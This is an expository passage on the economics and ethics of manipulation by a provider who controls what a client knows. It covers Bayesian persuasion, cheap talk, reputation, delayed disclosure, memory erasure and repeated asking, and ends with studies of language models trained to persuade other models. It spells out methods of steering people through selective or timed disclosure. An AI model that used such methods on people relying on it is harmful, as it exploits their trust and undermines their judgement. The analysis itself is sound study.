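# Manipulation by an agent that controls the information available to people it repeatedly serves

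## One party serves another and controls what it knows

Many people rely on someone who serves them repeatedly and also decides part of what they know. A financial adviser recommends investments to the same saver every month, after reading reports that the saver never opens. A physician proposes treatments and describes their risks. In this report, the *provider* is the party that serves, and the *client* is the person who receives the service and makes the choices. A provider with some control over the client's information can steer her choices without force and often without lying. Decision theory and game theory address how far such steering can go, while ethics addresses when it wrongs the client.

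Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists three broad ways to change what somebody does: changing incentives through rewards or threats, making an act easier to carry out, and controlling information. Controlling information changes only the client's beliefs about her options and their payoffs, not the options or payoffs themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe the problem as persuading a rational agent "by controlling her informational environment", which includes much more than talk.

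### Four things a provider can control

The most familiar way for a provider to control what a client knows is through what it tells them. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die of it. Both statements are true, but some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear the survival rate, according to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), a survey article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

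A provider can also control what a client observes for herself. A software company that offers a free trial decides which functions the trial includes and how long it runs. The customer draws conclusions from her own use rather than from what anyone tells her, but the company has chosen what she could find out.

Dentistry involves a mild form of control over what the client remembers. Some sedatives keep a patient awake but stop her from forming memories, so she decides whether to come back for the next treatment without knowing how much the last one hurt.

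Finally, the serving party may control the record of past dealings, such as reviews, ratings, account histories and minutes of meetings. An online shop does this when it deletes its worst reviews. Unlike memory, a record lies outside the client's head and usually includes other people's experience, so a client who has forgotten nothing may still misjudge a shop because of what the shop removed.

### Beliefs, disclosure rules and recall

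Suppose that rain falls on 20 days in 100, and that a walker knows this. Her *prior*, the probability she gives to rain before she hears any message, is 0.2. A weather service announces "rain" on every day when rain is coming, and also on one dry day in four. Over 100 days it announces rain 40 times, on the 20 wet days and on 20 of the 80 dry ones. Half of the announcements precede real rain. So the walker's *posterior*, her probability after the message, is 0.5 when she hears "rain" and 0 when she hears "dry". Bayes's rule gives the same numbers in general form:

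P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

The service follows a *disclosure rule*, a plan that determines which message the client gets in each state of the world. The plan may include chance, as it does here for dry days. Economists call it a signal or an information structure. How strong a message is as evidence depends on this rule, not just on the wording. If the service had announced rain every day, hearing "rain" would have left the walker's probability of rain at 0.2. A *naive client* ignores the rule and takes the message at face value, so she treats "rain" as certain rain.

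A disclosure rule can consist of actions instead of words. Kamenica reviews a model of speed traps in which the police decide how predictable their patrols are. If they patrol the same miles of road every day, drivers know exactly where they can speed. If they pick new places at random each morning, a driver on any given mile knows only the ratio of police to miles. Each degree of predictability, including those in between, is a different disclosure rule.

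*Commitment* means that something binds the provider to a disclosure rule that the client knows. In Kamenica's account of the standard model, the provider picks the rule and the client sees it. Chance then determines the state of the world and, through the rule, the message. The client reads the message and acts. The provider cannot change the rule after seeing the state. In practice, commitment has various sources. A school's grading policy is public, so employers know roughly what a grade means. Prosecutors in the United States must hand over evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Economists call communication "cheap talk" when nothing binds the provider and sending a message does not directly affect its payoff.

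All this assumes that the client remembers what she learns. Game theorists call the full version of that assumption *perfect recall*. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, trace the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall to Kuhn's work of 1953. They define a person's experience at any point as the sequence of situations she has faced and actions she has taken. She has perfect recall if any two points she cannot tell apart follow the same experience. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, follow an earlier result in splitting this into three conditions: she never forgets what she did, she never forgets what she knew, and she can always tell past, present and future apart. The third condition fails if she is *absent-minded*, meaning that she cannot tell whether she has already faced the present choice. An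 example is a driver on a dark motorway who does not know whether she has passed the first exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein exclude notes and other external aids from their model, but remark that people can affect what they remember. The exclusion matters when a provider keeps a client's notes, because the provider then partly determines whether she has perfect recall. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player gains by acquiring perfect recall and find that in general the gain has no upper limit. They then relate the gain to features of the game, including how many times in a row the player can enter the same situation without noticing.

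### When free information cannot hurt

According to a classic result, free information never lowers the expected payoff of a person deciding alone. The best-known proof is I. J. Good's from 1967, which uses the decision theory L. J. Savage published in 1954. Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early form of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

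The walker can illustrate it. Say that carrying an umbrella costs her 1 unit of bother and getting wet costs 4. With no forecast she does best to leave the umbrella at home, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 a day. With the forecast she carries it on the 40 days in 100 when she hears "rain" and never gets wet, so her cost falls to 0.4. A useless forecast would have left her at 0.8, no worse than before. The general argument compares two ways of choosing:

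max over acts of Σ P(message) × E[payoff of act | message] ≤ Σ P(message) × max over acts of E[payoff of act | message]

On the left she must pick one act for all messages, while on the right she picks the best act for each. Since she is free to pick the same act every time, the right-hand side cannot be smaller.

The result needs assumptions, and a provider can break several of them. The information must be free, and the client must update correctly. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, states this second condition as revising beliefs by conditionalization (applying Bayes's rule) on things learned for certain, and extends the proof to uncertain evidence. The client must also forget nothing between message and act, and no other player may react to her being informed. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem is not a platitude and may be false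 even when these assumptions hold. They argue that the sound advice is narrower: to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and to look first only when looking is a way of doing that.

Information can hurt the person who receives it if others know she will have it and change their behaviour in advance. Suppose two growers sell the same crop, and a large total harvest lowers the price for both. If the first grower knows that the second will inspect his field before she plants, he plants more than he otherwise would. Her best response is to plant less, and she earns less than if both had planted without seeing the other's field. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove that, generically, a small increase in a player's information can leave that player worse off in every game, unless one restricts in advance which features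 of the game may change.

A player can even gain by being able to forget. Someone selling a secret will not show it before payment, and the buyer will not pay before seeing it, a deadlock known as Arrow's information paradox. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that lets the buyer inspect the secret and then erases it from her mind if she declines to buy. The seller can then show it safely, which makes the trade possible. Forgetting helps here because the buyer chooses it and the seller knows about it, but it does damage when she doesn't know it is happening. If a client hears ten reports on a product and someone secretly erases the three bad ones from her memory, she will judge the product by the seven good ones and may well do worse than if she had heard none.

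Commitment restores part of the reassurance. If a client knows the rule and the provider cannot depart from it, she is in the same position as the walker, and within a single decision she does not lose on average by listening. But she may gain very little, and a client who is wrong about the rule has no guarantee against losing on average.

### An adviser who earns a fee on every purchase

A small investment problem has all the pieces. Each day a fund is either good or bad. It is good with probability 0.3, independently of every other day. The client can buy or not buy. Buying pays her +1 if the fund is good and −1 if it is bad, and not buying pays 0. Her adviser knows each day which it is, and he earns a fee whenever she buys, whatever the fund's state. (The +1 and −1 already allow for any part of the fee that falls on her.)

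If the client's posterior that the fund is good is *p*, buying pays her on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

which is at least zero only when *p* is at least 0.5. She therefore buys only at a posterior of 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the usual convention in these models is that she then does what the adviser prefers. Her prior of 0.3 is below the threshold, so with no advice at all she stays out, and the adviser earns nothing.

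The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow, whose example has a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The judge starts at a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The fund example suits repeated service better because an adviser meets the same client every morning. Unlike in the courtroom example, what the client learns afterward depends on her choice. If she buys, she soon learns from her gain or loss what the fund was, but if she stays out, she may never learn unless the adviser tells her.

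### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation can be defined as steering a person's choice by means that bypass or distort her judgement. It differs from coercion, which works by threats or force, and from rational persuasion, which gives her reasons and lets her weigh them. Under this definition, an adviser who chooses his messages for the sake of his fee manipulates his client if he erases her memory of last week's losses, or if he sends a message that works only because she misunderstands where it came from.

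Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation, and control over information is one of the disputed cases. The survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that someone could manipulate others with accurate information merely by choosing which facts to supply. It also considers the common defence that some choice of framing is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to state either the survival rate or the death rate first. The reply is that passengers on a packed train cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door. Economists use the word "manipulate" more freely. Kamenica and Gentzkow write of a sender who means to manipulate the receiver's action, although their receiver knows the rule, understands the sender's motive and updates without error. The receiver's judgement is much less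 clearly distorted here than in the case of the erased memory.

### Why repetition matters

Repeated dealings give the client evidence about the provider. She can use last month's results to learn how the adviser behaves, but not how the fund is doing today, because the fund's performance each day is independent of its performance on other days.

An investor can learn something about her adviser's honesty even if she never sees how the fund did. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), the receiver tracks how often each message arrives, so the sender can depart from the expected reporting rule only in ways that leave those frequencies unchanged. An adviser who calls the fund good on nine days in ten cannot be reporting truthfully if it is good on only three. He could match the expected count by calling it good on the wrong three days, but he gains nothing by this if his fee doesn't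 depend on whether the fund is good. With long repetition, such a sender can earn as much as one who could commit to a reporting rule in advance.

The classic work on reputation, which Fudenberg and Levine began in 1989, likewise shows that a patient seller can secure a high payoff by building a good reputation with successive buyers. Those results assume that buyers see the seller's whole history, or a long enough part of it in exact order. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) drops that assumption, partly because people who bought long ago may forget what happened. Most models of this sort have many buyers who each act once, so they only loosely fit a single returning client, who relies on her own memory for much of what strangers would learn from a public record.

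The design of the record matters as much as its existence, and more detail does not always improve communication. In *Persuasion for the long run*, a sender's only source of credibility is a public record of past accuracy. If all feedback is public, keeping the sender honest often requires punishments that lower payoffs along the way, even when everyone can monitor accuracy perfectly. A record that publishes only coarse summary statistics avoids that loss. The power to erase a record can hurt the provider that has it. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a patient firm can pay to erase its record. Building a reputation then takes longer and brings the firm no return, even if only a small fraction of firms can both sell poor goods and erase the evidence.

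Repetition also lets the provider shape later choices through earlier ones. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a seller of used phones who can admit that a phone is in poor condition, which may lose a sale today but preserves trust for future dealings. Buyers in the model see only a summary score built from a censored sample of past sales, which raises the question of whether the seller does best by repeatedly building trust and then exploiting it. Similarly, the fund adviser can give accurate advice for months, then use the client's trust when a purchase matters most to him. His warnings are hard to check because if he talks her out of buying on a day when she would have made money, she loses nothing and never learns that she missed a gain.

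## Choosing what the client is told

The fund adviser could build trust and exploit it later because he had not committed to a way of reporting. Suppose he now commits to a disclosure rule, and the client knows about his fee and applies Bayes's rule correctly. He can still sell to her twice as often as he would by reporting the truth every day.

### The best rule for the fund adviser

Two simple rules give a baseline. If the adviser says nothing, the client never buys, as before. If the adviser reports truthfully, the client buys on the 30 good days in every 100 and gains 0.3 a day on average.

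Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best rule by asking which posteriors the adviser can bring about. A message works like a label that sorts days into piles, and the client's posterior after hearing it is the share of good days in that pile. However the adviser sorts 100 days, the piles together contain 30 good ones. The posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must therefore average to the prior:

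Σ P(message) × P(good | message) = P(good) = 0.3

Kamenica notes that this is the only restriction. Any set of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some rule, and Bayes's rule turned round gives that rule:

P(message | state) = P(state | message) × P(message) / P(state)

The adviser wants to say "buy" on as many days as possible, but the client follows the advice only if at least half of those days are good. Since 30 days in 100 are good, the adviser can also say "buy" on 30 bad days, for a total of 60. The formula then gives a probability of saying "buy" of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 on a good day and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 on a bad one. The client wins on 30 of the 60 days she buys and loses on the other 30, so she averages 0 a day, the same as she would have earned with no adviser.

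Under this rule, the fund is always bad when the adviser says "don't buy". He never says it on a good day, because each good day on which he says "buy" lets him say "buy" on one more bad day as well. Only his recommendations to buy are unreliable, since the fund is bad on half the days he makes them.

A graph gives the same answer. The horizontal axis shows the client's posterior and the vertical axis shows the adviser's payoff, which is 0 up to a posterior of 0.5, where it jumps to 1. The *concave envelope* is the lowest concave curve that nowhere falls below the payoff, like a string stretched over the graph from above. It rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, the most the adviser can earn per day. He should aim for the posteriors at the two ends of the sloping segment, 0 and 0.5.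 If the prior were 0.6, the payoff would already equal the envelope, and he would do best to keep quiet, since she would buy anyway.

A provider can use coarse grades instead of randomizing its reports on bad days. Suppose fund quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the client buys only if she expects at least 0.7. With exact quality figures, she buys 30% of the time. With a single pass mark at 0.4, every fund that passes has an expected quality of 0.7, halfway between 0.4 and 1, so she buys 60% of the time. Kamenica reviews the general method for such cases, in which only the quality the client expects matters to the provider, and reports that when quality varies continuously and the client has finitely many options, rules without randomness do as well as rules with it.

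A client can get a better deal if she is able to check for herself. If she can learn the day's true state at a cost of 0.2, then at a posterior of 0.5 she would rather check than buy blindly, and after checking she buys only if the fund is good. To stop her from checking, the adviser has to raise the posterior behind "buy" to 0.8. He can then say "buy" on only 37.5 days in 100, and her average gain rises to 0.225 a day. Kamenica cites a model by Matyskova in which the provider can always do as well with a rule that gives the client no reason to check. The client's option to check never helps the provider, and in some cases it leaves the client worse off too.

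### Unbacked claims and hard evidence

Without the commitment, the adviser can say whatever he likes each morning. Crawford and Sobel gave the standard account of such cheap talk in 1982. If the word "buy" could raise the client's posterior to 0.5, he would say it every day, because he earns the fee whether the day is good or bad. But then only 30 in 100 of his recommendations would precede a good day, and her posterior would fall back to 0.3. In equilibrium she ignores him and he sells nothing. In their model, imprecise messages can still be informative when the two parties' interests are close enough, but this adviser wants the sale in every state. He would pay a good deal to be able to commit, since it would gain him 60 sales in every 100 days.

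The outcome changes again if he has evidence he cannot forge, such as an audited report, but may withhold it. Grossman and Milgrom each studied this case in 1981. He shows the report on good days and would like to stay quiet on bad ones, but the client knows he would have shown a good report, so she takes his silence as bad news. If there are more than two grades of quality, the best funds disclose, which lowers the average quality of the silent ones, so the best of those disclose too, and so on. The result is full disclosure, with 30 sales in 100, and the client gets the whole value of the information.

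That reasoning holds only if the client knows that the adviser has the report. If the prior is raised to 0.6, she buys unless something dissuades her. If she also takes the adviser's silence to mean that there is no news, he hides every bad report and she buys every day, earning 0.2 on average. A client who sees the same documents but correctly infers from his silence that the report is bad earns 0.6.

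Kamenica reports that a provider who can disclose or withhold verifiable results as he likes does as well as he would with full commitment if he first chooses publicly how much he will privately find out. The fund adviser, for example, could order a crude test that passes every good fund and 3/7 of bad ones. He then hides nothing he knows, because he has chosen not to learn more than the test result. A pass is the best evidence anyone has, so he shows it whenever he gets it, and the client buys on 60 days in 100.

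### Holding a message back

The concave envelope came out of work on repeated dealings. Between 1966 and 1968, the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists, including Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. They worried that the American negotiating strategy might reveal to the Russians what the American arsenal contained over a series of conferences. In their model, the informed side's moves serve as its messages, so it has to weigh the benefit of using its knowledge now against what the other side will learn from watching.

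Fund days are independent, so today's message does not affect what the client believes tomorrow. When the state of the world persists, the agent can also influence the client's beliefs through the timing of its messages. In *Beeps*, Ely (2016) analyses a worker who stops work to check her email once her estimate of the probability that a message has arrived reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and emails arrive at random at an average rate of one an hour. Her employer wants her to keep working and controls whether and when her computer beeps.

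If the computer is set never to beep, the probability that an email has arrived by time *t* (in hours) is 1 − e^(−*t*). This reaches 0.5 after ln 2 = 0.69 hours, so she works for about 42 minutes. If the computer beeps as soon as an email arrives, she knows that none has arrived while it is silent, so she works until the first email, 60 minutes on average.

The employer does much better with a beep that comes 42 minutes after the email. No beep can sound in the first 42 minutes, so the silence carries no information and the worker's belief that an email has come climbs to 0.5, as it would without beeps. After that, silence means that no email had come up to 42 minutes ago, and the chance that one has come since stays at exactly 0.5 until the beep. She keeps working until then, which is on average 60 + 42 = 102 minutes. Ely's formulas give the same three figures when nobody discounts the future.

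An employer might instead announce only some emails, chosen at random. If three in four emails trigger an immediate beep, Ely's formula gives 70 minutes, and no other proportion does much better. A late message works better because it is perfectly accurate about a past moment, which keeps the worker's belief about the present right at her threshold. She fully understands the arrangement and receives no false message.

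### When today's best message is tomorrow's mistake

A rule is *myopic* if it does the best for the provider at each moment and ignores the effect on later beliefs. The delayed beep is myopic, and so, trivially, is the best rule for the fund. Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Persuasion with Two States*, attribute the success of myopic rules to the client's small number of choices. Earlier work shows that the myopic rule is optimal when the world switches at random between two states and a client who thinks only about the present has two actions. They show that it can fail to be optimal with three or more actions, and identify where this happens.

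A wine merchant, for example, might have stock that is good 40% of the time over the long run, with quality changing as new deliveries come in. A customer buys one case if she thinks the probability that the wine is good is at least 0.3, two if it is at least 0.6, and three if it is at least 0.9. Each further case is worth slightly less to the merchant. If he tells her nothing, her estimate drifts toward 0.4.

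Suppose her belief is 0.2, below the long-run average. The merchant should use messages that move it to either 0 or 0.3, which is also the myopic rule. Moving her belief to 0.3 wins him a sale now, and the drift in her belief also helps him.

When her belief is 0.7, its downward drift hurts the merchant. The myopic rule moves her belief to either 0.6 or 0.9, for the chance of selling a third case. But from 0.6 her belief immediately drifts below the threshold for two cases, while a merchant who stays silent keeps selling two cases until her belief falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Silence is therefore better for beliefs just above 0.6. For beliefs just under 0.9, she is so close to buying a third case that he should speak, but his messages should move her belief to either 0.9 or a cutoff somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Once her belief is at the cutoff, he should stay silent. So when she thinks well of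 the wine, he tells her less about it than a myopic merchant would.

The result assumes two states, diminishing returns to the provider and a client who considers only the present. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also mention an earlier finding by Renault, Solan and Vieille that with more than two states, the provider's best rule can be non-myopic even when the client has only two actions.

### Paying the client in information

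The provider can also influence clients who look ahead by threatening to stop informing them. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, compute how much the provider gains from this threat when he can commit to a plan for all periods. His best plan is to make recommendations until the client disobeys one, and then never send her anything useful again.

Their example has three states and three actions, which could describe a client choosing among an adviser's three funds. Each day exactly one fund does well: A with probability 0.2, B with 0.3 and C with 0.5. The client gains 1 if she picks that fund. The adviser earns 1 if she picks A, 0.5 if she picks B and 0 if she picks C. Without advice, she picks C and averages 0.5. The adviser's best one-day rule earns him an average of 0.7 and leaves hers at 0.5.

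Over two days, with a client who values both days equally, he can do better. On the first day he recommends A regardless of what he knows. Following him gives her 0.2, 0.3 less than she would get alone. On the second day he gives her good advice, worth 0.8 to her, 0.3 more than she would get alone. If she refuses on the first day, he withholds the advice on the second, so refusing gains her nothing. He earns 1 and then 0.55, an average of 0.775.

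The adviser gains less from this scheme when the client is impatient. If her *discount factor*, the weight she gives a payoff tomorrow relative to one today, is 0.7, he averages only 0.728 over 20 days. He has to exploit her in short spells and compensate her promptly after each one, because he would have to compensate her much more if she had to wait. If her discount factor is below about 0.5, he gains nothing over repeating the one-day rule.

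In the original fund case, the threat of silence adds nothing, however patient the client is. Li and Lin show that, in the limit of a long horizon and a very patient client, the provider can earn what the best one-day rule would earn if the client had to accept or reject his advice as a whole, without judging each recommendation separately. With three funds, this lets him offset a bad recommendation of A with good advice about the others. With a single fund, not buying always pays 0, so all her gains and losses come from the "buy" days. Accepting the advice as a whole is then the same decision as accepting the "buy" message, and he can again make at most 60 sales in 100. Each extra sale on a bad day earns him one fee and costs her 1, and he has to forgo one fee to repay her later.

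*Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) studies information as a reward when the client can adjust her action by degrees. In one example, a source leaks secrets to a news outlet and wants slanted coverage in return. The outlet wants its coverage to match the facts, while the source wants it shifted from them by a fixed amount. The facts drift over time, and the outlet learns them only from the source, who sees every story. Both sides dislike random errors, so the source has a reason to inform the outlet well, but an outlet that already knows a lot has less to lose if the leaks stop.

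A two-period version shows the terms of the trade. Let *b* be the slant in the first story and *v* the outlet's remaining uncertainty (the variance of its estimate) after the first leak. If both periods count equally and the facts carry over with a fresh disturbance of variance 1, the outlet goes along as long as

*b*² ≤ *v* + 1

where the right-hand side is its loss from getting no leak in the second period. A source who wants a slant of 1 can tell the outlet everything (*v* = 0) and still get it, because the fresh disturbance alone makes the next leak valuable enough. A source who wants a slant of 3 settles for 1.5 and leaves a variance of 1.25 in place to get even that.

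With an unlimited horizon, a source who wants a large slant relative to how fast the facts change starts by reporting them with a delay. The delay and the slant both shrink over time, until the delay reaches zero at some finite date. From then on, the outlet always knows the current facts but still prints a fixed slant, because the facts keep changing and its knowledge soon goes out of date. This arrangement requires the source to see the stories. If he could not, Ball notes, the outlet would always print its best estimate and the source would do best to tell it everything.

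In a third kind of relationship, the client decides when to stop listening. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) returns to the example of the prosecutor, who now faces an impatient jury and benefits from a long trial as well as from a conviction. The prosecutor's best one-shot rule gives the jury no net benefit from the evidence, so the jury would not wait for it. The prosecutor has to release more information than in the one-shot case to make waiting worthwhile.

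What he looks for depends on how he values delay. If he values it more in trials that end in conviction, he should search for an alibi: each day without one raises the jury's belief in guilt a little, until it is high enough to convict. If he prefers his convictions early, he should search for fingerprints, which prove guilt at once when they turn up. (Neither search should be drawn out if he strongly dislikes uncertainty about the length of the trial.)

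Koh and colleagues also prove that the provider in such stopping problems never needs to commit to a plan in advance. He always has an optimal plan that he will want to continue at every later date, provided he is committed from one instant to the next. Under this plan he releases as much information as possible along the way, so that stopping stays attractive to the client and he has a reason to keep to the plan later. This works because nobody can take information back once the client has it, which is no longer true if the provider can erase her memories.

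### Records, and reputation in place of commitment

Clients may doubt that a provider keeps to his rule even when he is committed to it. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) models a seller who is bound to a rule and a series of buyers who can see past messages, purchases and payoffs. The buyers start out trusting the rule, but they compare it with the alternative that the messages are meaningless and merely arrive with the announced frequencies. They stop listening once the record is sufficiently more probable under that alternative than under the rule.

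Ko's main example has the same numbers as the fund. A "buy" message followed by a good result has probability 0.3 if the 60% rule is genuine and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 if the messages are meaningless. For a "buy" followed by a bad result, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.42 respectively. So every successful purchase multiplies the odds that the messages are meaningless by 0.6, and every failed one multiplies them by 1.4. Days without a purchase leave the odds unchanged, because nobody finds out what the fund did.

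Buyers who give up when this ratio passes 1.39 therefore leave if their first purchase fails, which happens half the time. They never return, because a buyer who stays out sees no evidence that could restore her trust. In Ko's simulation, with 100,000 runs of 200 periods, the probability that buyers still trust the seller falls to about 0.32. His sales drop to 0.32 × 0.6, or about 19 in 100, compared with 30 under full disclosure, where no purchase ever fails and buyers never grow more suspicious. A patient seller choosing between these two rules does better with full disclosure when the buyers' threshold is below a value between 1.6 and 1.7. A rule partway between the two can do better still.

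The buyers who leave are mistaken, because the rule was genuine. They lose nothing by leaving, since the 60% rule was worth 0 a day to them. Only the seller loses, which gives him a reason to share more of the value.

Providers who want the client to hold back are much safer. In Ko's other example, a traffic authority puts up signs warning of speed checks, including on some roads without any. Drivers who obey a sign never learn whether police were there, and drivers who speed where there is no sign never meet police, as the authority announced. No possible record counts against the rule, so the authority can keep using its best one-shot rule forever. An adviser paid to talk clients out of a purchase would be protected in the same way.

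If nothing binds the provider in the first place, the value of future business can keep him honest. Let the client trust the fund adviser until he once recommends a bad fund, and ignore him from then on. On a bad day he can lie and earn one fee, after which he earns nothing, or tell the truth and go on earning 0.3 a day from tomorrow. With a discount factor of δ, truth pays if

0.3 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

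which requires δ to be at least 0.77. A reasonably patient adviser can therefore sustain full disclosure with no commitment.

The more profitable 60% rule is harder to sustain this way, because half of all purchases fail even when he follows it, so a failed purchase does not prove a lie. The client can only compare long-run averages, and after an unlucky run she will sometimes punish an adviser who followed the rule. A coarse public record, as in *Persuasion for the long run*, avoids this waste.

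Reputation can also depend on the client's uncertainty about what kind of provider she has. Ko cites a model of this kind by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti. If the client thinks her adviser may be someone who always follows a fixed rule, each warning he issues is evidence that he is, since an adviser who cared only about today's fee would never issue one. An opportunist who understands this has a reason to issue warnings too. If he values the future enough, he can behave much like an adviser bound by a rule, but he loses his reason to do so once one sale is worth more to him than all later ones.

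### Clients who get it wrong

Commitment guarantees nothing to a client who makes errors. The table below shows how each kind of error harms the client in the fund case. In every row, the adviser knows how the client thinks and picks the rule that sells the most. All figures are for 100 days, of which 30 are good.

| Client | Bad days with a "buy" message | Purchases | Client's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
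| Makes no errors | 43% | 60 | 0 |
| Moves only half as far from her prior as she should | 18% | 43 | +17 |
| Moves one and a half times as far as she should | 56% | 69 | −9 |
| Starts from a prior of 0.4 instead of 0.3 | 67% | 77 | −17 |
| Takes every "buy" at face value | 100% | 100 | −40 |

Slow updating protects the stubborn client, because the adviser has to give her stronger evidence before she will buy. The client with the wrong prior knows the adviser's rule and applies Bayes's rule correctly, yet she would be better off with no adviser. The naive client loses the most, and the adviser does not need to commit to a rule when advising her.

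Kamenica describes a result by Alonso and Câmara in which the provider almost always gains from designing some message if the client's prior differs from his and her action depends only on her average estimate of the state. This holds even when she is already too optimistic, and so mistaken in his favour. Full disclosure would correct her optimism, but partial disclosure can increase it.

All of this assumes that the fund adviser knows the client's prior. Li and Lin show how he can learn it. If he says "buy" on every good day and on a share *x* of bad days, she follows him only if her prior is at least *x* / (1 + *x*). If she buys when *x* = 3/7, her prior is at least 0.3, and if she refuses when *x* = 2/3, it is below 0.4. By adjusting *x*, he can halve the remaining range of possible priors with each recommendation.

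A client who realises that the provider is learning from her choices can refuse good offers to seem more sceptical than she is, hoping for better information later. Li and Lin's algorithm counters this by waiting before it acts on her choices. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a wait of ten periods, pretending can gain her at most 0.07 times the largest payoff available in one period, compared with 2.3 times with no wait. She therefore won't pretend when she would lose more than that by doing so. The provider's average shortfall, compared with what he could earn if he knew her prior, then shrinks quickly toward zero. A more patient client is easier to influence by threatening to withhold information, but her prior is harder to learn. If she values the future as much as the present, no algorithm can guarantee that the shortfall will shrink in this way.

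Li and Lin have language models in mind. Their leading example is a company that charges business customers by the amount of text its model processes and privately estimates whether the model can handle a request. The company earns more if the customer goes ahead with the request, whether or not the answer will be any good.

### Language models in persuasion games

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested how well language models persuade in a setting built on the theory. They took claims from four collections of human arguments, including the debating site debate.org and the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One model, the sender, tried to move another, the receiver, toward endorsing a claim. The receiver chose among seven responses, and the sender scored higher the closer the choice came to full endorsement. Games consisted of either a single message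 or several rounds.

The senders included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Newer systems have since overtaken all of them. The receiver was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model. Cheng and You report that stronger senders moved the receiver considerably further and adapted what they disclosed as the exchange went on. They also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller sender, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rewarding it for each improvement over the result the receiver's prior would have produced. Its results were comparable to those of much larger models, and the gains carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

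To check whether the receiver was a reasonable stand-in for a person, 45 people reviewed 149 three-round transcripts with DeepSeek-R1 as the sender. Their ratings supported the view that the receiver changed its mind in sensible directions and by sensible amounts. The reviewers were observers rather than targets of the persuasion, so the study does not measure how much the sender would have changed people's minds.

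The set-up also differs from Bayesian persuasion in the way that matters most for the client, because the sender neither announces a rule in advance nor is bound by one. In the training games, it learns the true state and can then write any message. The fund adviser with unbacked claims is in the same position, and a fully rational client would ignore him because his reward does not depend on the truth. Part of the trained senders' success may therefore come from a receiver that trusts arguments more than it should, as the naive client in the table does. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the receiver the sender's rule in some games and hiding it in others.

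## Erasing memories and asking again

The computer game *Planescape: Torment* (1999) contains a short tale about three wishes. A hag asks an old man, who can't remember who he is, for his third wish. He protests that he has not had the first two. In the version a player posted in Ur_Vile_Wedge's forum thread *Yves-Tale Chaser (minor spoilers)*, she explains that his second wish was for her to put everything back as it was before the first, which is why he remembers nothing. He doesn't believe her, but he sees no harm in wishing, so he asks to know who he is. As she grants this, she tells him that it was also his first wish. In the retelling in Tribality's article *Planescape*, the man is the game's hero. Learning who he was hurt him so much that he immediately wished to forget, and once he had forgotten, he wished to know again.

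Everything the hag tells the man is true. She admits that he has had two wishes and describes the second, withholding only what the first one was. Had he known that, he could have worked out that he once had the answer and used a wish to get rid of it. Each wish makes sense given what he knows when he makes it, so she doesn't have to mislead him about his present options. If wishes were unlimited and she earned a fee on each, as the fund adviser does on each purchase, she could sell him the same two wishes indefinitely.

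Unlike the providers in the last section, a provider that can erase what a client has learned can repeat a request the client has refused and hide how its past advice turned out.

### Asking until the client agrees

Suppose a salesman telephones a man with severe memory loss and offers to repair his roof, which needs no repair. On each call the man agrees with probability 0.05, and afterwards he remembers nothing of it. The chance that he has agreed at least once after *n* calls is

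1 − 0.95^*n*

which is about 51% after 14 calls and 95% after 59. The salesman does not have to become more persuasive, because he can keep calling until he gets the rare yes. A man with a working memory would become suspicious long before the 59th call.

The formula assumes that the calls are independent, as they would be if the man's answer depended on a mood that changed at random from call to call. But the 5% may instead describe differences between people. If one person in 20 always agrees and everyone else always refuses, calling the same man 59 times is no more likely to succeed than calling him once.

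The man's answer might also depend entirely on how the salesman words the offer. Erasing his memory then returns him to the same state each time, so the same words get the same refusal, and the salesman has to try new ones. If he has 20 scripts and exactly one works, he finds it after 10.5 calls on average and 20 at most. If each call instead had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, he would need 20 calls on average and could never be sure of succeeding. He learns from each refusal which script to drop, while the man learns nothing. Once he has found the script that works, he can open with it the next time he has something to sell.

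### What a yes is worth after hidden refusals

People often treat a client's agreement as evidence that a proposal is good. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a careful client accepts a good one with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.05. If she considers each proposal once, her acceptance raises the probability that it is good to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

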